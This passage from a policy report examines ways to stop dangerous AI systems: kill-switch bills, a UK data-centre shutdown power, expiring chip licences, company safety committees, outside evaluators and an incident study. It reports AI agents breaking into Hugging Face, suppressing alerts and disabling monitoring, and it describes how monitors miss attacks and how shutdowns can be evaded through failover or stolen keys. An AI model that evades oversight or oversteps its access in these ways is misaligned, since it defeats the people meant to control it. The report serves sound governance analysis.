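CISA's readiness is also doubtful. The agency would have 90 days to write the rules, and it might later have to decide whether a model had concealed its intentions, which even specialists find hard to establish. On 17 November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, urged Congress to make sure CISA has enough staff, technology and money for the work it already does, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department already tests models through CAISI, so it may have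 more of the necessary expertise.

Others think a switch is not enough. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI supports the bill but wants further measures against superintelligent AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of such systems and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

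### Where the bill stands in December 2026

In late November the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu has said that Congress could pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it.

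Its chances may be better next year. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on what a final AI law should include or whether it should override state laws. Lieu wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would block new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, although Trahan has since outlined a version that would keep the more protective state laws.

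President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. They would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. One of the new House Democrats will be Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

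## Orders to data centres and licences built into chips

Under both bills in Congress, the developer would normally switch off its own model. A government could instead order the data centre that runs the model to shut down. It could also require AI chips to stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their licence. British MPs proposed the data-centre power in June 2026, and the chips are still at the design stage.

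### The British amendment

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates Britain's 2018 rules on the computer systems behind essential services such as energy and water. It extends those rules to data centres that can supply at least one megawatt to their computing equipment, or ten if they serve only their owner, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

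Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a shutdown power in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). His eleven co-sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked with him on the text, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

The amendment would have let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. Even if Parliament had passed the amendment, nobody could have ordered a shutdown until ministers had written those regulations.

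The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a "catastrophic risk". This term meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

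Like the Kill Switch Act, the amendment therefore required something to have gone wrong already. The AI system also had to be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. An unreleased model in a laboratory would have met neither condition, although Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the power would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

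The amendment would have required data-centre operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. These are restart conditions of a sort, although the amendment did not specify who would judge whether the steps were good enough.

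An operator that ignored these duties would have committed an offence. If officials reasonably believed that an offence was happening or about to happen, the regulations could have let them close the premises or turn the systems off themselves. EU regulators have no such power over a general-purpose model, and Homeland Security would not get one under the Kill Switch Act. However, the amendment did not list obeying the shutdown order among the operator's duties. Unless ministers added that duty in the regulations, an operator with perfect equipment could have refused to use it without clearly committing the offence.

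Sobel told the Commons that any operator served with an order could go to the High Court immediately, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. But the text, as reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have given operators this right only after officials had stepped in over a suspected offence. The court could then have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or awarded compensation. An operator that had only received an order would probably have had to seek ordinary judicial review.

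The minister would also have had to report each order to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. In a debate, the minister would have had to defend the decision while people still remembered the outage, although the debate could not have reopened the data centre.

### The government's reply

The Commons debated the amendment on 16 June, four days after the American order against Fable. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Bill already let the government direct a regulated organisation when an actual or threatened compromise of its systems endangered national security. He said such a direction could make the organisation "cease using and isolate an AI model".

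This power is broader than Sobel's in one respect, because a threat is enough to trigger it. But as Narayan described it, the minister can direct only an organisation whose own system is compromised. A minister could tell a hospital to stop using a model that had infected its network. It is less clear whether the minister could order a data centre to stop a model running there from attacking the hospital if the data centre's own systems were working normally.

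The existing power also does not ensure that anyone has a working way to shut a system down. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the Bill lacks an adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems. In February, the Liberal Democrat David Chadwick had moved an amendment to let directions require organisations to "remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). He evidently thought the Bill should make this explicit.

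Sobel did not push his amendment to a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, and the Bill then passed the Commons without a recorded vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed another kill switch in the House of Lords. The government resisted it, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the separate objection that British firms would still depend too heavily on foreign technology.

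On 19 October the government tabled an amendment of its own, intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause that would allow officials to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This could help officials tell when a system needs to be stopped, but it does not give them the power to stop it.

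It is uncertain even how much information it would provide. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new AI clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. By December 2026, the government had accepted neither kill-switch amendment.

### Practising a shutdown

ControlAI's call for regular shutdown drills is worth keeping even without the rest of the amendment. Without drills, a company that believes it can stop a model in five minutes may discover only in an emergency that the one engineer with the right password can't be reached.

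A useful drill would start with an order sent at an unexpected hour. Staff would confirm that the order was genuine, find every machine running the named model, stop them and check that no requests were still getting through. An observer would time each step. Meanwhile, an ambulance service that used the model could practise ranking calls by hand.

Drills that stop a live model interrupt service to its customers, so companies will be tempted to test only the telephone line. A reasonable compromise would be to test communications often and occasionally shut down one part of the service when usage is low, with advance notice to hospitals. Sobel's amendment left the frequency and content of the exercises to regulations.

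A drill also measures only how fast people carry out an order, which was the quick part of Arbitrum's repair in May 2026. Ministers would need to practise making the decision too, with incomplete evidence and a developer disputing it.

### California's duty on hosts

SB 1047 contained an earlier version of the data-centre power. It would have applied to operators of large computing clusters (machines connected closely enough to train a model together). When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to check who the customer was and whether they intended to train one. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down the machines that the customer used to train or run models.

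The California duty applied to individual customers, so a host could have cut off a dangerous one without shutting down others in the same building, such as a bank. But no official could have ordered the host to act, and a host would have been reluctant to cut off a valuable customer. A better law would combine California's requirement that hosts be able to stop individual customers with a British minister's power to order the stop.

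### Where the order would miss

Suppose a developer runs the same model in London, Dublin and Virginia, and the British minister closes the London site. The developer's software will probably treat this like a power cut and send London's requests to Dublin. Companies build this automatic switching, called failover, to keep a service running when a site goes down. Users in Britain might notice only slightly slower answers.

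The minister would therefore need to shut down the machines in London and also stop traffic to the model. The developer controls that traffic, so the minister would again need its cooperation, unless Britain blocked the service at internet providers, as Indonesia did with Grok. The Bill applies to foreign operators that deliver data-centre services in Britain, according to Mondaq, but British officials cannot enter a data centre in Virginia. Perez proposes orders to infrastructure companies as only one of several points at which a system could be stopped.

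Failover makes shutting down a data centre less effective against the model, and the shutdown can still disrupt the site's other users. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, warns that shutting down shared infrastructure to stop one agent would also halt unrelated work. According to Westminster Brief, Onwurah told the Commons that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market and that the government does not track how much it depends on them. A minister ordering one of their sites to close might therefore not know which public services it would disrupt.

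The opinion piece recommends that organisations instead learn to revoke a single agent's passwords and access, but this does not help when the developer itself runs the agent and refuses to stop it.

Copies elsewhere would keep running, including any made from published weights. The government made a similar point about the Lords amendment, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad.

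This objection is strong against expecting one country to end a danger everywhere, but weaker against a narrower power. If agents in a London data centre were attacking British hospitals, stopping those agents would end that attack or at least force whoever ran them to find new machines. An order is most useful when the system is hard to move, perhaps because it needs thousands of scarce chips in one place.

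### A licence that runs out

Digital signatures make it possible to stop chips without anyone sending an order or entering a building. A licensing body signs messages with a secret number called a private key. Each chip holds a matching public key, which it can use to check that a signature is genuine but not to forge one.

James Petrie's 2025 paper *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* uses such signatures in a design for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large models. A licence of this kind could work as follows:

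1. The manufacturer builds the public key into the chip, along with a counter showing how much use the chip has left.
2. Before the counter reaches zero, the chip generates a random number, and its owner sends that number to the licensing body.
3. If the body agrees to renew, it signs a licence containing the random number and a new allowance, such as enough computing for a week.
4. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the random number is the one it just generated.
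5. The chip adds the allowance to its counter and discards the random number.
6. The counter runs down as the chip works. If it reaches zero before another licence arrives, a circuit blocks the chip's essential operations.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing last week's licence. Counting work avoids relying on a clock that the owner might set back. But an owner could leave some chips idle and save their allowance for later, so a week's worth of computing might last longer than a week.

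Under this system the chips stop by default, so whoever wants them to keep running has to act. A regulator that suspects a danger can withhold a signature without first winning a lawsuit.

With a weekly licence, a refusal can also take days to have effect. If the licensing body decides to stop a system the day after renewing its licence, the chips may run for six more days, far longer than agents that break into a company in an afternoon would need.

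An hourly licence would allow a faster stop, but no committee can review a system every hour. The licensing body would have to sign each licence automatically unless a member objected, so whoever wanted the stop would again have to act.

### Several signatures

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield et al., 2024) proposes that several parties share control over whether a risky training run can start. The same method could govern a model already serving customers, but a mistaken refusal would then do more harm because people would already depend on the model.

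A chip can enforce the rule by storing five public keys and requiring valid signatures from, say, any three of their holders. Alternatively, each of the five parties can hold part of a single private key, with at least three needed to produce a valid signature. The shared key keeps the chip simpler because it checks only one signature, but separate keys make it easier to see who approved a renewal.

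Requiring signatures to continue reverses the earlier voting rules, because a party votes to stop the chips by refusing to sign. If all five parties must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, as under the one-of-five rule for stopping. If only two must sign, a party that wants a stop needs three others to refuse as well.

| Signatures needed to renew, out of 5 | Refusals or lost keys that stop the chips | Stolen keys that keep them running |
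|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Two of the five keyholders can therefore block renewal under the four-signature rule, while under the two-signature rule two can renew the licence even if the other three object. The developer could hold one of the five keys without being able to prevent a stop on its own. But if it controlled enough keyholders to meet the signature requirement, it could renew its own licence forever.

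Absence matters more here than in a vote to stop, because failing to sign a renewal has the same effect as objecting to it. In the earlier invented example, each party wrongly objects to a safe system 5% of the time. If three signatures are needed, a safe system has a 0.12% chance of losing its licence at each renewal. That chance rises to 2.4% if each party is also unavailable for 10% of renewals. With weekly renewals and independent mistakes, the chance of at least one needless stop in a year rises from about 6% to 72%.

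Parties could reduce that risk by appointing deputies and by signing several days before the old licence expires, which leaves time to find a missing member. A longer licence would need fewer renewals but would leave a dangerous system running for longer after a refusal.

The licence also applies to a chip, whereas the dispute is usually about a model. Refusing to renew the licences for all of Anthropic's chips in June 2026 would have stopped its older models as well as Fable. If the licensing body had refused renewal for only some chips, Anthropic could have moved Fable to the others. To stop only one model, a licensing scheme would need chips that can detect what they are running, and a developer could try to disguise that.

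### How ready the chips are

The components are ordinary. Phones already check signatures before starting their software, and Petrie writes that manufacturers could build his design from standard circuit parts. The hard problem is protecting a chip from an owner with a laboratory, expensive equipment and plenty of time.

His answer is to put thousands of independent "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block checks licences itself, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many to use the chip freely. The paper examines possible attacks, but this is weaker evidence of security than letting hostile experts try to break finished chips. The feature is meant for a future generation of accelerators.

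Another 2025 proposal, for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", would add a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to monitor how the accelerator is used. This could eventually help to stop one model while leaving others running. It is also more complicated, so there would be more opportunities for attacks and mistakes.

A government could not count on either design in an emergency today. Chip makers would first have to design, test and manufacture the new accelerators, and developers would have to buy them in large numbers.

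### Stolen keys, political misuse and old chips

A thief who stole the key to an ordinary kill switch could turn everything off, while one who stole a licensing key could issue licences and keep chips running after the legitimate body had refused to license them. If each licence requires three of five signatures, a thief needs three keys. The keys are preferably kept in different countries and on different kinds of equipment.

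Losing keys is the opposite danger. Under the three-signature rule, the chips would keep working if two keys were lost but stop if three were. An attacker could also try to cause an outage by cutting the licensing body off from its customers. Backup keys and a reserve allowance for hospitals would help, but the backups could also be stolen, and a reserve would let a dangerous system run for longer.

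The chips would also need a way to accept new keys when old ones were lost or stolen. If three of the five key holders could approve a replacement, a thief with three keys could replace all five. Requiring more time and more signatures to replace keys would make this harder.

Political misuse is harder to prevent with technology. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued in 2025 that its chips should not contain kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. MPs raised the same concern in the debate on Sobel's amendment. According to Hansard, Matt Western said that Norway and Denmark had found that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches, which could have disabled their public transport.

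After the Fable suspension, Britain would have similar reason to worry about a licence controlled from Washington. Giving keys to several countries would make it harder for one government to punish a company or an ally, but it would also let a group of governments protect a favoured developer by continuing to sign. Requiring written reasons for each refusal would at least expose some abuses. A country that feared losing access could insist on a reserve allowance before buying the chips.

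None of this works on chips already sold without the necessary circuits. Another example from the Commons debate is John Deere, which remotely locked more than two dozen tractors that Russian forces stole in Ukraine in 2022. The company could do this because it had built in the lock before selling them. A software update might add a licence check to some existing AI chips, but an owner who controlled the machines could remove it more easily than a check built into the circuits.

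Old chips would gradually matter less as faster ones replaced them. If the world's total AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips needed licences, the old ones would provide an eighth of the total after three years, even if none wore out. That could make it difficult to train a new frontier model without a licence. But running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one, so someone with a downloaded copy could keep using it on old chips for years.

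## Boards, partners and outside evaluators that could overrule management

Licensed chips are years away, but some people inside or close to the AI companies can already say no to executives. OpenAI has a safety committee, Anthropic has a trust that chooses directors, and both companies have promised to let in outside evaluators. These people have closer access to the evidence than any regulator. But most of their power concerns what a company releases or who sits on its board, and little of it clearly applies to a model that customers are already using.

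### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the business that makes ChatGPT. In October 2025 that business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change because they supervise charities, and each obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting.

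The commitments keep the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-person committee, according to the Associated Press' *Who is Zico Kolter?* He does not sit on the business's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the safety information its directors get. The agreements name him as chair but don't describe how the other members are chosen. A board normally fills its own committees, so the nonprofit's directors can presumably appoint and replace those members.

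The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can do so even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Neither state's document mentions stopping a model that is already running.

The committee arguably has the power to suspend a deployed model. It oversees "model development and deployment", and cutting off users is one way to reduce a deployed model's risk. It would be odd if the committee could block a model before launch but could not suspend it once it proved dangerous. But the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release is the most severe measure available, and suspending a service that people rely on is more severe.

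The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. That would let the committee block a new version, but leaving the old one running may not count as an action that needs approval. A September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's powers might settle the question, but it is apparently not public, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), an analysis by critics of the restructuring. For now, the only stop the committee can clearly order is halting a release.

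It is also unclear whether the committee has ever done so. Kolter told the Associated Press that it could request delays until OpenAI met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company's head of safety systems explained the September 2026 decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and does not suggest that the committee overruled anyone.

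### What the attorneys general can enforce

California can take disputes over its agreement with OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. OpenAI must also notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority. If the company took away the committee's powers or ignored its order to halt a release, the attorney general would have a good case.

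Making a reluctant committee act would be harder. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors owe a duty to its mission. But the state would have to show that the directors had breached that duty, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Neither agreement lets an attorney general directly order a model shut down.

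Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she expected a safety expert on the board to report any problems immediately, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). Her office's list of commitments does not include that duty. California's agreement provides for quarterly meetings with senior staff and "timely information" about operations. A year later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, complained that OpenAI had not answered his detailed questions about its security incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

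Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, neither of which depends on the 2025 agreement. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

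The state wants court-ordered changes, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count them differently, but the court-ordered changes would probably still matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack.

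### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to check new models before the public used them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used the then-unreleased GPT-4.

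Microsoft first denied this. After the article appeared, it confirmed that small Bing tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Microsoft said the board approved them later. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

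The test was small and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone, but the companies' joint board could not stop one of them from running a model on its own servers. A licence requiring both companies' signatures, like those proposed for chips, would have prevented the test. Even an automatic notice to both boards whenever a model went live would have let the directors learn of the test without relying on a chance conversation.

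### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove some of its directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow to a majority of the board. They must also receive notice of certain major corporate changes.

The trustees cannot order staff to switch off a model. To stop Fable against the chief executive's wishes, they would have had to persuade the directors or replace those they had appointed. The directors could then have instructed the chief executive to stop it, or dismissed him. This might resolve a disagreement that had lasted for months, but it is too slow for an attack that takes an afternoon. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

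OpenAI's nonprofit has a similar power over the directors of the business, but the two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business.

OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to overrule management in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode suggests that a board can have the legal power to replace an executive and still lose if employees and investors side with him, although these directors were not trying to stop a model.

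### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Press reports said that the accord also covered a board committee.

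President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The one-page document does not describe how the outside reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A board committee could stop a running model only if its company gave it that power.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and linked the agreements to its promises under the accord. Anthropic had already chosen Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture.

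| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access to agreed models and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | One training run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
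| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's safety tests after training | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside OpenAI's models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Faculty | Anthropic's safety practices | Anthropic pays; the rules on access and reporting were unsettled in October |

OpenAI's evaluators can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that no regulator sees routinely. But none of them can read staff's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can ask for others. OpenAI may also withhold information to protect security or intellectual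 property, or because it is technically hard to provide, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The company says this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is the check most relevant to a refusal, because a developer that has promised to suspend a model under certain conditions may later deny that they exist.

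Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones, which presumably include Faculty.

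If Apollo discovered in its second month that a model already serving customers was hiding its actions, it could tell OpenAI at once and publish its findings later. None of the announced arrangements lets an evaluator order a stop or requires the developer to respond by a deadline. Perez makes a similar point about the September proposals, which address how fast companies develop AI but not how anyone would stop a system in operation.

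Evaluators also depend on being invited back. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

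Faculty's position is more awkward because its parent company, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded teams should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI is also trying to stop its agents faster. An AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write out as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, Axios reports. For severe problems, OpenAI wants a shutdown that needs no human decision. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

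Under the 30-minute rule, as with an expiring licence, the system is stopped when there is doubt, so a shutdown does not have to wait while staff argue or look for someone senior. But OpenAI chooses what triggers the alarm and can turn the monitor off. Automatic shutdown therefore helps most when the developer does not know what its system is doing, and hardly at all when the developer knows but does not think it is dangerous.

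The monitors are also unreliable. In tests of Anthropic's monitoring, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. According to the Associated Press account of Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Sending a copy of each serious alert to Kolter's committee, through a channel the agents could not reach, would make it harder for agents or managers to hide one.

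### Contracts with hosts and customers

A cloud host may be able to stop a developer without any new law. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon or anyone else. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon used its contract to cut off the social network Parler over violent posts. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

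Parler found another host and returned about a month later, but a frontier model would be harder to move. However, a large developer negotiates its own contract, which is usually private and may give the host weaker rights than the standard one. A host may also hesitate to cut off a major customer. In June 2026, Amazon took its concerns about Fable to Anthropic and the government.

Customers who stop using a model protect only themselves and the people they serve. A hospital group could also negotiate a right to have the developer disable an agent within an hour, keep its logs and supply an earlier version in the meantime. If enough large customers had such clauses and all made the same complaint, the developer would find it expensive to keep the agent running. A small retailer usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

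### Whether inside bodies are worth having

A committee like Kolter's can meet the same evening, and the company can show it trade secrets that it would fight to keep from a regulator. The committee doesn't have to establish jurisdiction or prove that anyone broke a law. People who already know the system also have an advantage when the evidence is incomplete. If such a committee had power over running models, it could act in the hours before any procedure under the EU's AI Act had properly begun.

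Boards, partners and outside evaluators depend on the company for information, and sometimes for their positions or income. Shareholders in OpenAI's business can remove up to a third of its directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain also points to a financial incentive, because the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the business's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Employees who help outsiders may also be taking a risk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly. All three have since criticised the new arrangements for making it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi.

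Most of these bodies have no duty to the public. OpenAI's nonprofit directors are an exception, because their duty is to a mission of benefiting humanity, and two attorneys general can enforce that duty. But the committee's proceedings are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether it has stood up to management or never needed to.

OpenAI could fix some of this without waiting for Congress. Its nonprofit could state publicly that the committee may suspend a running model, let evaluators report serious findings directly to the committee, and require the committee to tell both attorneys general within a day if management refuses an order. The attorneys general could then go to court with the committee's finding of danger, which would be far stronger evidence than an outside regulator could gather in that time.

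## A study of 1,400 incidents and a proposal for several stopping points

Cruise's cars, Grok and Fable each faced an outside authority that wanted to stop them and could, but most harmful AI systems never do. For the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, Perez examined about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of those he kept in the study, nothing stopped the system. He concludes that lawmakers should give up looking for a single kill switch. He proposes that several companies each be required to keep their part of an AI system stoppable, and that a public authority be able to order them to act.

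### How the study worked

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Perez's copy, from May 2026, held 1,480 entries going back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, then applied the rules to the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents in the first round. For each incident, both received the same summary and up to eight reports, but not each other's answers. They assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

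An apology, a lawsuit, a later patch or a withdrawal after the harm was over did not count as a stop. When the models disagreed, Perez decided some cases himself and applied fixed rules to others. If the rules did not settle a case, he chose the answer that hurt his own argument, such as counting a doubtful stop as a stop. He publicly registered this procedure before applying it to the whole set, but after looking at how the models disagreed on 200 incidents.

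### Who did the stopping

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
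| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The built-in switch that politicians often mention was the least common of the five. Public authorities, courts, and platform or cloud companies together account for 133 stops, or about 11% of incidents. Perez did not record whether the developer had objected, so this figure does not show how often they succeeded against unwilling developers.

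The distinction between stopping a system and reacting afterwards is also unclear. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. The study does not count this as a stop, but it does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Both decisions came after the harm, so it is unclear why the study classifies them differently.

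### Was the missing piece legal or technical?

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if one missing requirement had been met. Perez asked whether that requirement was new technology or the legal authority to use existing technology.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, would have been easy to switch off, but there was no legal mechanism for doing so. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges let it continue. A Tesla that drove under a white lorry in 2016, killing the car's driver, lacked the technical means to trigger a stop because its cameras could not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky.

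| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Legal authority was the gap in only 5 of the 35 cases involving agents and other systems that act with little supervision. A new power to order a stop would therefore do little about such systems unless someone were also required to build the means of stopping them. But 23 of the 30 technical gaps in this group involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents, which is weak evidence about systems like the retailer's refund agent.

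The overall figure of 80% has a bigger weakness. Perez's rules required both models to code harms from AI-made content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 incidents coded that way. If all 249 were counted as missing technology instead, the legal share would fall to about 41%.

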